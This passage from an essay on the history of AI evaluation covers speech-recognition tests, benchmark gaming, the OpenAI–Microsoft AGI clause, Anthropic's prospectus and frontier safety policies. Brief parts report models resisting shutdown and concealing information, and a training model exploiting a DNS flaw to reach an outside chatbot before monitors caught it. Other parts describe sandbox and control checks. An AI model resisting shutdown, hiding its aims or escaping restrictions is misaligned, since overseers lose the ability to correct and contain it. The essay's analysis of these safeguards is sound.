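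Researchers also gained a way to notice small improvements, which add up over time. Doug Paul of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 1991 that a "very simple" change to how his program modelled the length of sounds had cut its errors by about a tenth, for example from 4.0 to 3.6 per cent. An audience at a demonstration would not have noticed this improvement, and few colleagues could have confirmed it before 1987.

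The clearest evidence that researchers valued the tests is that some took part even though DARPA did not fund them and could not require them to. Three of the fourteen papers at the February 1991 session came from such groups, one in Quebec and two at Bell Laboratories, where Pierce's letter had once ended work on speech recognition. One of the Bell papers used its own way of testing, so its results could not be compared with the others, but the group said it was building a module that would let it take the standard test. Pallett and his colleagues reported that "volunteers" from Canada, France, Germany and Britain joined the tests of late 1993.

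### Complaints, and the charge of narrowing

Some researchers disliked being graded. Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared it to "being in first grade again". At the 1991 session Makhoul objected that the air travel tests left "too many uncontrolled variables", such as the training data each team used, for anyone to learn much from comparing the scores. BBN wanted every team to also report results under one baseline condition. SRI hesitated because it feared choosing the wrong one.

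Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, objected that researchers had tuned the leading method for years, so almost any really new one would do worse at first. He argued that if everybody pursued whatever lowered the error rate this year, they would abandon ideas that might have worked better in ten years. He described cases in which researchers improved recognition in the end after first raising the error rate, once to 130 per cent.

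A sponsor could meet Bourlard's objection by asking how fast a method was improving as well as how well it scored. The history of hidden Markov models is also some evidence against the objection. They were unfashionable in 1987, and the tests helped them displace the rules that experts preferred. But they had been around since the 1960s, and BBN entered with a program that could already compete, whereas Bourlard was worried about ideas at a much earlier stage.

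Koch and Peterson extend this worry to the whole field. In their account, early AI had rival camps with no agreed way to settle disputes until DARPA made accuracy on a sponsor's task the value that mattered most. Researchers could then get their work taken seriously without a grand theory of intelligence, and several statistical methods flourished side by side in the 1990s and 2000s. But publication came to depend on beating the best score, so the safest course was to make small improvements to the leading method.

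After 2012 the leading method was the deep neural network, which gained most from fast graphics chips and huge datasets. Technology companies could afford both, and other approaches faded. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that the gains from adding data and computing might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed". They call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning that one method dominates the field. In their view, this brought progress but produced programs that are harder to explain and need far more data and electricity.

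Koch and Peterson support this with 45 interviews and some 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords belonging to five approaches and estimated how quickly new work on each appeared. The rate for deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. They count a flat rate as a decline because the field was growing so fast, which is fair if the question is each method's share.

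The figures are good evidence that researchers crowded into deep learning, but weak evidence that benchmarks caused this. The counts begin six years after DARPA's first test, so they cannot show whether the field had been more varied before. Koch and Peterson themselves describe researchers competing on benchmarks for the next two decades while still pursuing many methods. The crowding began when the chips and datasets arrived, and Koch and Peterson give these and the companies' money a large role. Their keywords also can't distinguish methods that researchers abandoned because they scored badly from those they abandoned because they did not work. A comparison with a similar science that had no shared tests might separate these causes.

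Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, think shared tests were good for neural networks, which many researchers had been slow to appreciate because they had no way to check whether the idea was sound. They also complain that the literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which publication depends on numbers and little else. Their first point counts against Bourlard, because it makes neural networks a second outside approach, after hidden Markov models, that shared tests helped.

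### What a score can justify

Freiesleben and Zezulka require unseen test items and a proper random sample for drawing wider conclusions from a score. The Resource Management tests fell short of both conditions. Some grammars in the first round had drawn on the test sentences. The Bureau also picked sentences that speakers had recorded consecutively, and Pallett noticed that speakers tended to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually towards the end.

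These faults distort a program's error rate more than its ranking. When every program is tested on the same unrepresentative sentences, the better one usually still scores higher. The 1991 scores therefore supported the claim that CMU's program beat most of its rivals on scripted ship questions. They were poor evidence of how often it would have misheard a sailor, and Murveit's estimate of 15 per cent for unscripted speech suggests how far off they might have been.

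Developers can also exploit a closed set of test items without cheating. Church and Liberman give an example from WordNet, a large database of English words and the links between them. To make a benchmark, researchers hide some of the links and test whether programs can restore them. Synonyms come in groups, so if *car* links to *auto* and *auto* links to *automobile*, then *car* must link to *automobile*. If that link is missing from the training data, it is probably in the test. A program can score very well by elimination, as bridge players do when they count cards, without using any knowledge of words. The researchers who fitted their grammars to BBN's list of sentences had a similar advantage.

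In 1987 DARPA chose the tasks, and the official vocabulary included "PACFLT", for the Pacific Fleet. The Pentagon now has a different difficulty, because companies have since taken over much of the research. Koch and Peterson estimate that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Companies and leading universities now produce most of the benchmarks that researchers use.

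In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue that the Defense Department cannot tell whether the AI it buys will work in war. They counted 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. Well-known benchmarks use fixed questions with clear answers, whereas commanders have incomplete information and an enemy trying to deceive them. Jensen and Atalan concede that the department has guidelines for testing AI, but they find no collection of tests built around military work.

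Their count comes from a simple search of public papers, which would miss any tests the Pentagon keeps secret, so it probably overstates the gap. They are also promoting their own project, the Defense Benchmarking Suite, and they cite their institute's study of how language models behave in international crises as an example of good practice. Still, the mismatch they describe is real. SWE-bench uses actual software faults, so a buyer can put a price on each one a model repairs, but nobody can price a better battle plan that way.

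They want the Pentagon to test such systems the way it would test junior staff officers, on whether they understand a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They also want "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI, to measure how much the AI helps. The Navy did a rough version of this in the 1980s when it timed its battle management software, but an uplift study would also have to establish whether the plans were better.

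## Investors and today's capability measures

DARPA paid for the speech research, approved the task and read the scores. Today's leading AI developers get much of their money from private investors, who expect a profit. The terms are usually secret, but Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is well documented. For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on how capable that technology became.

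### The clause on artificial general intelligence

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI built AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026), a software developer, traces the clause's later wording through OpenAI's own announcements.

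| Terms | What would count as AGI | Who would decide | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The charter's definition, with no test attached | OpenAI's board, as the company later explained | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn the earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Not disclosed | Microsoft's commercial rights |
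| October 2025 | A definition in the contract, not published | OpenAI, subject to a panel of independent experts | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods, which would end in 2030 at the latest |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |

A DARPA contractor that met a milestone kept its funding. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI would have gained by announcing success and its investor would have lost, so each had a reason to read the definition in its own favour. A system might outperform accountants, translators and programmers at their jobs and still be unable to fit a pipe or nurse a patient. Whether such a system outperforms people at "most" valuable work depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

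The profit test settled that argument by measuring whether OpenAI could pay its earliest investors, including Microsoft, everything it owed them. OpenAI at the time limited how much profit its investors could ever receive, and the earliest investors' limits came to about $100 billion. The test protected Microsoft, which would lose the technology only when OpenAI could pay it in full. It was a poor measure of intelligence, since profit also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computers. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

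Neither company has published the 2023 agreement. Willison and The Decoder rely on a report by The Information, a technology news site, which described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder describes the profit figure as an addition to the charter's definition, but the report that Willison quotes mentions only the profits.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business, and Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth around $135 billion, Fortune reported. Any later declaration of AGI by OpenAI would need confirmation from a panel of outside experts. The panel resembled the neutral scorer of DARPA's speech tests, but the two companies' announcement specified no tasks or scores for it to use. Much less depended on its verdict, too, because Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed that one of them was AGI.

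OpenAI and Microsoft stated in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause no longer applies. Each revision, including this one, made Microsoft's income depend less on anyone's judgement of a machine.

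The largest promise in the industry led to a profit target and a panel, but there is no public sign that either company built a test of AGI for the contract.

### What Anthropic told the stock market

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the American public. Buyers can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits an important fact, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. American law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in first sales of shares. Courts are more lenient when a company has printed specific warnings beside a forecast. Dostert did not face this legal risk when he forecast machine translation within "five, perhaps three, years" in 1954.

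Anthropic gave investors many figures. The first four rows of the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the amended filing of 2 November, and *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). The last row comes from Rijo's earlier article, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
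|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year before | Sales | Whether customers paid for ability, convenience or something else |
| More than 1,900 customers above $1 million a year | How many large buyers Anthropic has | How easily they could leave |
| Net revenue retention of about 900 per cent | Existing customers' spending, compared with what the same customers spent earlier | How little they spent at first |
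| Over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue from models released in the six months before September | How fast customers adopt new models | Whether they would also adopt a rival's |
| About 40 per cent lower cost per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5 | What customers pay to get a piece of work done | Which tasks, and how often each model completes them |

Only the last figure directly concerns what a model does. Rijo calls it one of the few concrete product figures in the filing. Lorica's review covers revenue, computing costs, customers and contracts without mentioning a benchmark score. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes investors who also discussed growth, cash and computing bills. It includes a chart of revenue per employee, which had reached $6.6 million, close to Nvidia's.

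Investment analysts had reasons to care little about benchmark scores. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note written before the filing, estimates that a lead on a benchmark has a half-life of six to 12 months. Its analysts thought Anthropic's real advantage was Claude Code, a programming tool that customers had built into their procedures and would find hard to replace. Lorica is less sure, because many large customers can cut their spending before a contract ends.

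Revenue is a rough measure of ability. Anthropic reported that 5 to 7 per cent of recent revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and some outside experts told Fried that many of these customers were probably using Claude's answers to train other models. Revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) blames this partly on how Claude compared with rival models in practical use, but notes that some people blame the season.

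#### Firsts and warnings

Anthropic also used first demonstrations as evidence of ability, a kind of measure that researchers in the 1960s would have recognised. It told investors that NASA engineers had used Claude Code to plan a route for the Perseverance rover, which became "the first AI-planned drive on Mars". In a passage that Turner (2026) reprints in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, it also reported that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that "might have the potential to be developed into a novel ...". Each example describes one success, so readers cannot tell how often similar attempts failed.

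Anthropic hedged its larger promises in the same way, writing that it "believes" AI will greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially" curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease. It was blunter about some of the failures. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) quotes the company's warning that models, including its own, "have exhibited" attempts to resist being shut down and to conceal information. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline" because they are getting better at hiding their aims, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

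The legal rules probably explain much of the contrast. A company that promises a cure in its prospectus may have to defend the promise in court, and admitting a known fault protects it against the charge of hiding one. Anthropic spent about 94 of its prospectus's roughly 300 pages on risks. Nolan thinks the list may be the wildest a company has ever published before selling shares. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentioned the danger to humanity only briefly and played it down to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because a long list of risks can include a grave one without saying much about it.

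In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a more specific warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress because of AI. Investors therefore received one capability claim based on a definition Anthropic had written for another purpose.

Anthropic offers other readers quite different figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes telling the public how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure doesn't measure the code's quality.

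The automation of AI research also matters to investors. LeMagIT headlined its 2026 report on the prospectus *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90 per cent of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). Mowshowitz reads AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If he is right, investors can use a measure of how far AI has automated AI research to judge whether the plan is working, and the public can use it to judge how fast a danger is approaching. Anthropic says it publishes such measures to inform the public about the danger, and there is no public evidence that investors asked for them.

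### FrontierMath and GDPval

Developers have also paid for and built tests. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, published FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and a computer can check each answer. Glazer, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reported that the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent.

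On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only around then. In January 2025, after complaints, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed orally not to train its models on them.

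When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10 per cent. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. BBN was in a similar position in 1987, when it wrote the sentences DARPA used to test its own speech program. But the National Bureau of Standards published this along with the results, while most people who read about o3's score in December did not know who had paid for the problems.

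FrontierMath is good evidence that a developer can help pay for a test and control when the public learns of the payment. It is weak evidence of influence by investors. OpenAI needed harder problems because its models were solving most of the existing ones, and a company with no investors would have needed them too.

OpenAI built GDPval itself and published it in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how it works:

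1. OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to America's gross domestic product and picked 44 occupations in them that consist largely of work on a computer or on paper.
2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and each task came with an expert's finished version.
3. Other professionals compared a model's version with the expert's, without knowing which was which.

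The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good:

score = (comparisons the model won + ties) ÷ all comparisons

A model that produced work as good as the experts' would score at least 50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with about 48 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39. OpenAI published this result although a rival had won, and released 220 of the tasks for others to use. Both facts make it less likely that the company designed the test to favour its own products.

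GDPval covers the "economically valuable" work named in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI wrote the charter more than a year before Microsoft invested, which suggests that the Microsoft contract did not inspire the measure. Still, a comparison with paid professionals is useful for selling a product, and the tasks suit that purpose because each gives the model complete instructions and one attempt. OpenAI acknowledged that people at work often have to find out what the task is and revise the result after a colleague's comments, so a score of 50 per cent would not mean that a model could replace half of the professionals.

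### Choosing the best score

A developer can influence a measure it doesn't own by taking the test many times and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused several companies of this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from wins and losses.

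Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, which covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test unreleased versions privately and publish only the ratings they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, Meta would have gained by choosing the one with the highest rating, because every rating includes some luck. If luck moved ratings by a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher-rated of two identical models would score about 6 points above its true level on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 20 points above. To show that this luck exists, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and other models ranked between them.

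Singh and colleagues also found that the site gave some developers far more data than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models whose developers publish their internal settings had together received about 30 per cent. Developers could use this data to learn what visitors asked and liked. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data in which 70 per cent of the examples came from the site, it won about 50 per cent of the comparisons on a related test, against 23.5 per cent for a model trained without any examples from the site.

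The site's operators replied that anyone could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, that they had announced private testing in March 2024, and that ratings of unreleased models would not be useful to the public. They argued that the simulations of the advantage were flawed and that the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human voters, and they disputed the figures for open models. Fresh votes after a release should eventually correct a rating inflated by luck, which weakens the criticism of the long-run ranking. But readers of a launch announcement see the rating on the first day, before those votes come in.

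Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, which competes on the site and had tested private versions of its own models there. The operators had started the site as a university project, and in May 2025 they raised $100 million from investors for a company that runs it.

Llama 4 is the strongest evidence that the problem was real, because Meta optimised a model for the measure and published the score of a version its customers could not get. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating that put Llama 4 second on the site, but the rating belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when the site added it. The site's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules.

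### How buyers read the scores

Developers would gain a lot by inflating such scores if buyers believed them without question. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against using them, including academics, policy analysts, industry researchers and product developers. Most of the academics thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress. People in product and policy work used the scores to compare models, but often found them inadequate for making decisions.

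For the interviewees, a low score could stop a company from using a model, but a high score did not guarantee its use. Many found that the test did not match what they wanted to do, and some built their own. Hardy and colleagues cite an earlier study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which performed as well as their measured accuracy against experts' labels had suggested.

All 19 interviewees were in the United States. Hardy and colleagues found them through professional contacts, recommendations and social media, and interviewed them in September 2024. None of the categories they recruited consisted of investors, so the interviews cannot show how investors interpret a score. A larger, later survey of buyers points in the same direction. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55 per cent of 820 people who choose AI systems for their organisations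 named productivity as a measure of success, and 51 per cent named lower costs. Futurum sells advice to technology companies, and its respondents described what they value, which may differ from what persuades them to buy.

### Tests that began elsewhere

People with nothing to sell created the first measures of many abilities that developers now advertise. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, who were university researchers, collected 2,294 problems that programmers had reported in 12 public software projects and checked whether a model's repair passed the projects' own tests. The best model then solved about 2 per cent. Anthropic released Claude Code more than a year later, in February 2025, so the promise of revenue from that product cannot have led to the test.

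François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of coloured-grid puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because he thought the usual benchmarks rewarded stored knowledge and practice. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply. Years later, OpenAI advertised o3's scores on these puzzles and on FrontierMath in the same announcement. In both cases researchers had defined the ability first, as Highleyman had with his punched cards, and a company later chose to publicize the score.

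Independent testers also choose their own measures. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, times people on tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and reports the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and Anthropic cites METR's work as outside evidence in *When AI builds itself*. Testers still depend on developers for access to models before release. Anthropic plans to let several organisations station evaluators inside the company with access like that of its own risk assessors. PitchBook's analysts, who write for investors, noted that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on a checked version of SWE-bench, and relied on outside evaluations that ran the models under standard conditions.

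Customers may have shaped today's capability measures more than investors have. According to Hardy and colleagues, benchmarks in computing began as a way for buyers to compare hardware. Programmers were among the first heavy users of language models, so AI developers have good reason to measure how well their models fix software, whether or not they need to raise money.

Comparing developers with different sources of money is a rough way to check investors' influence on capability measures. Google and Meta pay for their AI mainly from advertising, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began with money from its founder's hedge fund. DeepSeek reported its score on SWE-bench Verified when it released its V3 model in December 2024, as its American rivals did. If pressure from outside investors determined which abilities developers measure, DeepSeek should have chosen different tests. Competition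 for the same users and the habits of the research field explain the shared choice better, although DeepSeek may have copied the tests that better-funded companies had made famous.

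## Safety evaluations and the promises behind them

Developers want high scores on the capability tests they advertise, but low scores on tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a high score there may force them to pay for safeguards or hold the model back. Low scores on these weapons tests do little to sell a model, and since 2023 developers have run them mainly because they promised to.

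AI companies made these promises mostly to people who do not fund them, including governments, the public and their own staff, but the promises still have commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that rivals almost always take more interest in a practice after hearing this a few times.

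### How a safety promise becomes a test

Most of the policies work in the same way:

1. The developer names a hazard, such as biological weapons.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that hazard much worse.
3. It commits itself to safeguards that must be in place at that level, or to stopping until they are.
4. It tests each new model to find out how far below the threshold the model is.

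Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments in explaining the latest rewrite of its policy. It published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

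A capability threshold, like the speech researchers' 1971 specification, sets the standard before the work is done. But developers mostly described their thresholds in words, whereas the speech researchers had mostly given figures, so someone has to turn each description into a test.

Anthropic's first policy included some figures for measuring how close a model was to a danger threshold. It required new tests whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements. It also set a sixfold buffer below each threshold, so a model that had only just passed could be scaled up to four times the effective compute before its next test and still be short of the danger level. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

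### Biological weapons, from the wording to the result

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testers have to decide how much help is significant. They can't measure that help by letting volunteers build a weapon, so they use substitute tests.

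The easiest indirect test of whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon is a set of biology questions. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to guide a beginner through the process, so a low score is good evidence that the risk is low. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. The questions were therefore useful while models failed them. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, and the company could no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk was either low or high.

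A closer substitute is a trial with people. Anthropic reported one in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, in which volunteers planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, and the margin of error on each score was about 13 points. The difference is still too large to put down to chance, but the trial scored only written plans.

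Laboratory experiments would come closest to measuring the risk. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

Anthropic therefore never established that a model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. They include programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic says it developed better blocking methods in order to keep its promise. But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and its statement that it could not rule out a crossing persuaded few of them.

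OpenAI has made similar assumptions. In December 2025 it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to a Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Once a developer assumes that a model has reached a risk level, the test for that level no longer affects its decisions, and attention moves to whether the safeguards work.

### The promise to pause

The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, also describe a commitment to pause. Anthropic kept this commitment through three revisions and dropped it in the fourth. The changelogs show how the measure and the commitment changed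 together.

| Version | What Anthropic measured | What it committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Results on tests fixed in advance | No training or release without the required safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whether it could argue that a model was far enough below each threshold; full tests every six months instead of three | The same |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same, with a new weapons threshold and two levels for automated AI research | The same, but no longer to define the next level's tests in advance |
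| 2.2, May 2025 | The same | The same, with less protection required against theft by insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Overall risk, in a report every three to six months | To delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | The same, with new definitions of two thresholds | The same; a trust may now demand outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with a narrower definition of automated AI research | The same |

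Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) names two situations in which the company will delay a highly capable model. In one, Anthropic is ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which Anthropic thinks is likely. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

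Anthropic also gave other reasons. It said that its test results were ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not provide some of the safeguards that higher levels would need. It cited a RAND study that found security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

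People who had followed the policy disagreed over whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, an Anthropic employee points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter replying to the post on the forum LessWrong says the original policy read as unconditional and that Anthropic's staff had described it that way in conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thinks admitting this is better than breaking them silently.

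The defence is right about the warning, but the warning was easy to miss. Anthropic's one-sentence summary of its promise in 2025 has no condition about competitors. A promise that its maker can rewrite is also much weaker than a DARPA contract, under which the agency could refuse to pay.

Anthropic can still pause, and it wrote in version 3.1 that it might do so outside the two situations. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic itself chose when to delay and for how long.

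### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows to 3 × 3 = 9 times its previous level each year. At double the pace, it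 would grow to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

In April, Anthropic's comparison was with the rate it would expect without AI's help. In July, it added a comparison with the fastest sustained rate it had observed before AI contributed much. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the fastest sustained growth in effective compute before AI contributed much was ninefold a year, that growth without AI's help would by now have slowed to fourfold, and that with AI's help it is sixteenfold.

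- April rule: 4 × 4 = 16, so progress has doubled and the model is over the line.
- July rule: progress must also reach 9 × 9 = 81, so the model is well short of it.

Anthropic says it revised the threshold to detect the start of runaway improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue without accelerating. That is a fair argument, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, the revision raised the threshold about three months after the company had set it, and crossing it triggers the commitments to delay and the duty to seek outside review. The revised threshold also requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. If the purpose was to avoid crossing the threshold, the revision did little good, as Anthropic told investors in November that it might be about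 to cross it.

### Reports instead of pass marks

Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the central measure has been the risk report. It covers what the models can do, how they tend to behave, how someone could cause a catastrophe with them and how well the safeguards work, and it ends with a judgement on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic used to ask whether a model had reached a set threshold, but now asks whether its own overall argument about risk is convincing. This makes the exercise closer to ALPAC's review than to DARPA's speech tests. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

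Outside reviewers are supposed to make up for this. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They judge the reasoning, the evidence and the cuts made for the public version. The policy requires such a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge it. Anthropic's models did not meet these conditions in February 2026, so the company began with trial reviews. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has been able to demand a review, and must approve the reviewers.

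This kind of reviewer checks an argument and may never run a test, so they will miss errors in the underlying measurements unless they ask to see the measurements.

### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, explains the separate precautions that protect people while a model is in research, in use by the company's own staff and on sale. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the checks in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

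| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Whether teams of its strongest models can break out |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages and source code | Whether the model slips past restrictions, how it behaves on replayed coding work, and how easily people can monitor it |
| Public release | Customers' own systems | Whether it withstands automated attacks; outsiders also test the most capable models |

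A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, so many of OpenAI's measurements are now of its own equipment. For example, its control system must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

On 20 September, a model training on a search task exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came before anyone gave the order to stop, so a 35-second limit would have saved very little time. OpenAI's other change addresses that longer delay with a monitor that stops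 the job automatically when a model reaches the internet. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, proposed documents that a developer should have to write before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. Under a threshold policy, a developer may continue until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires it to show safety first. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that arguments about AI are hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

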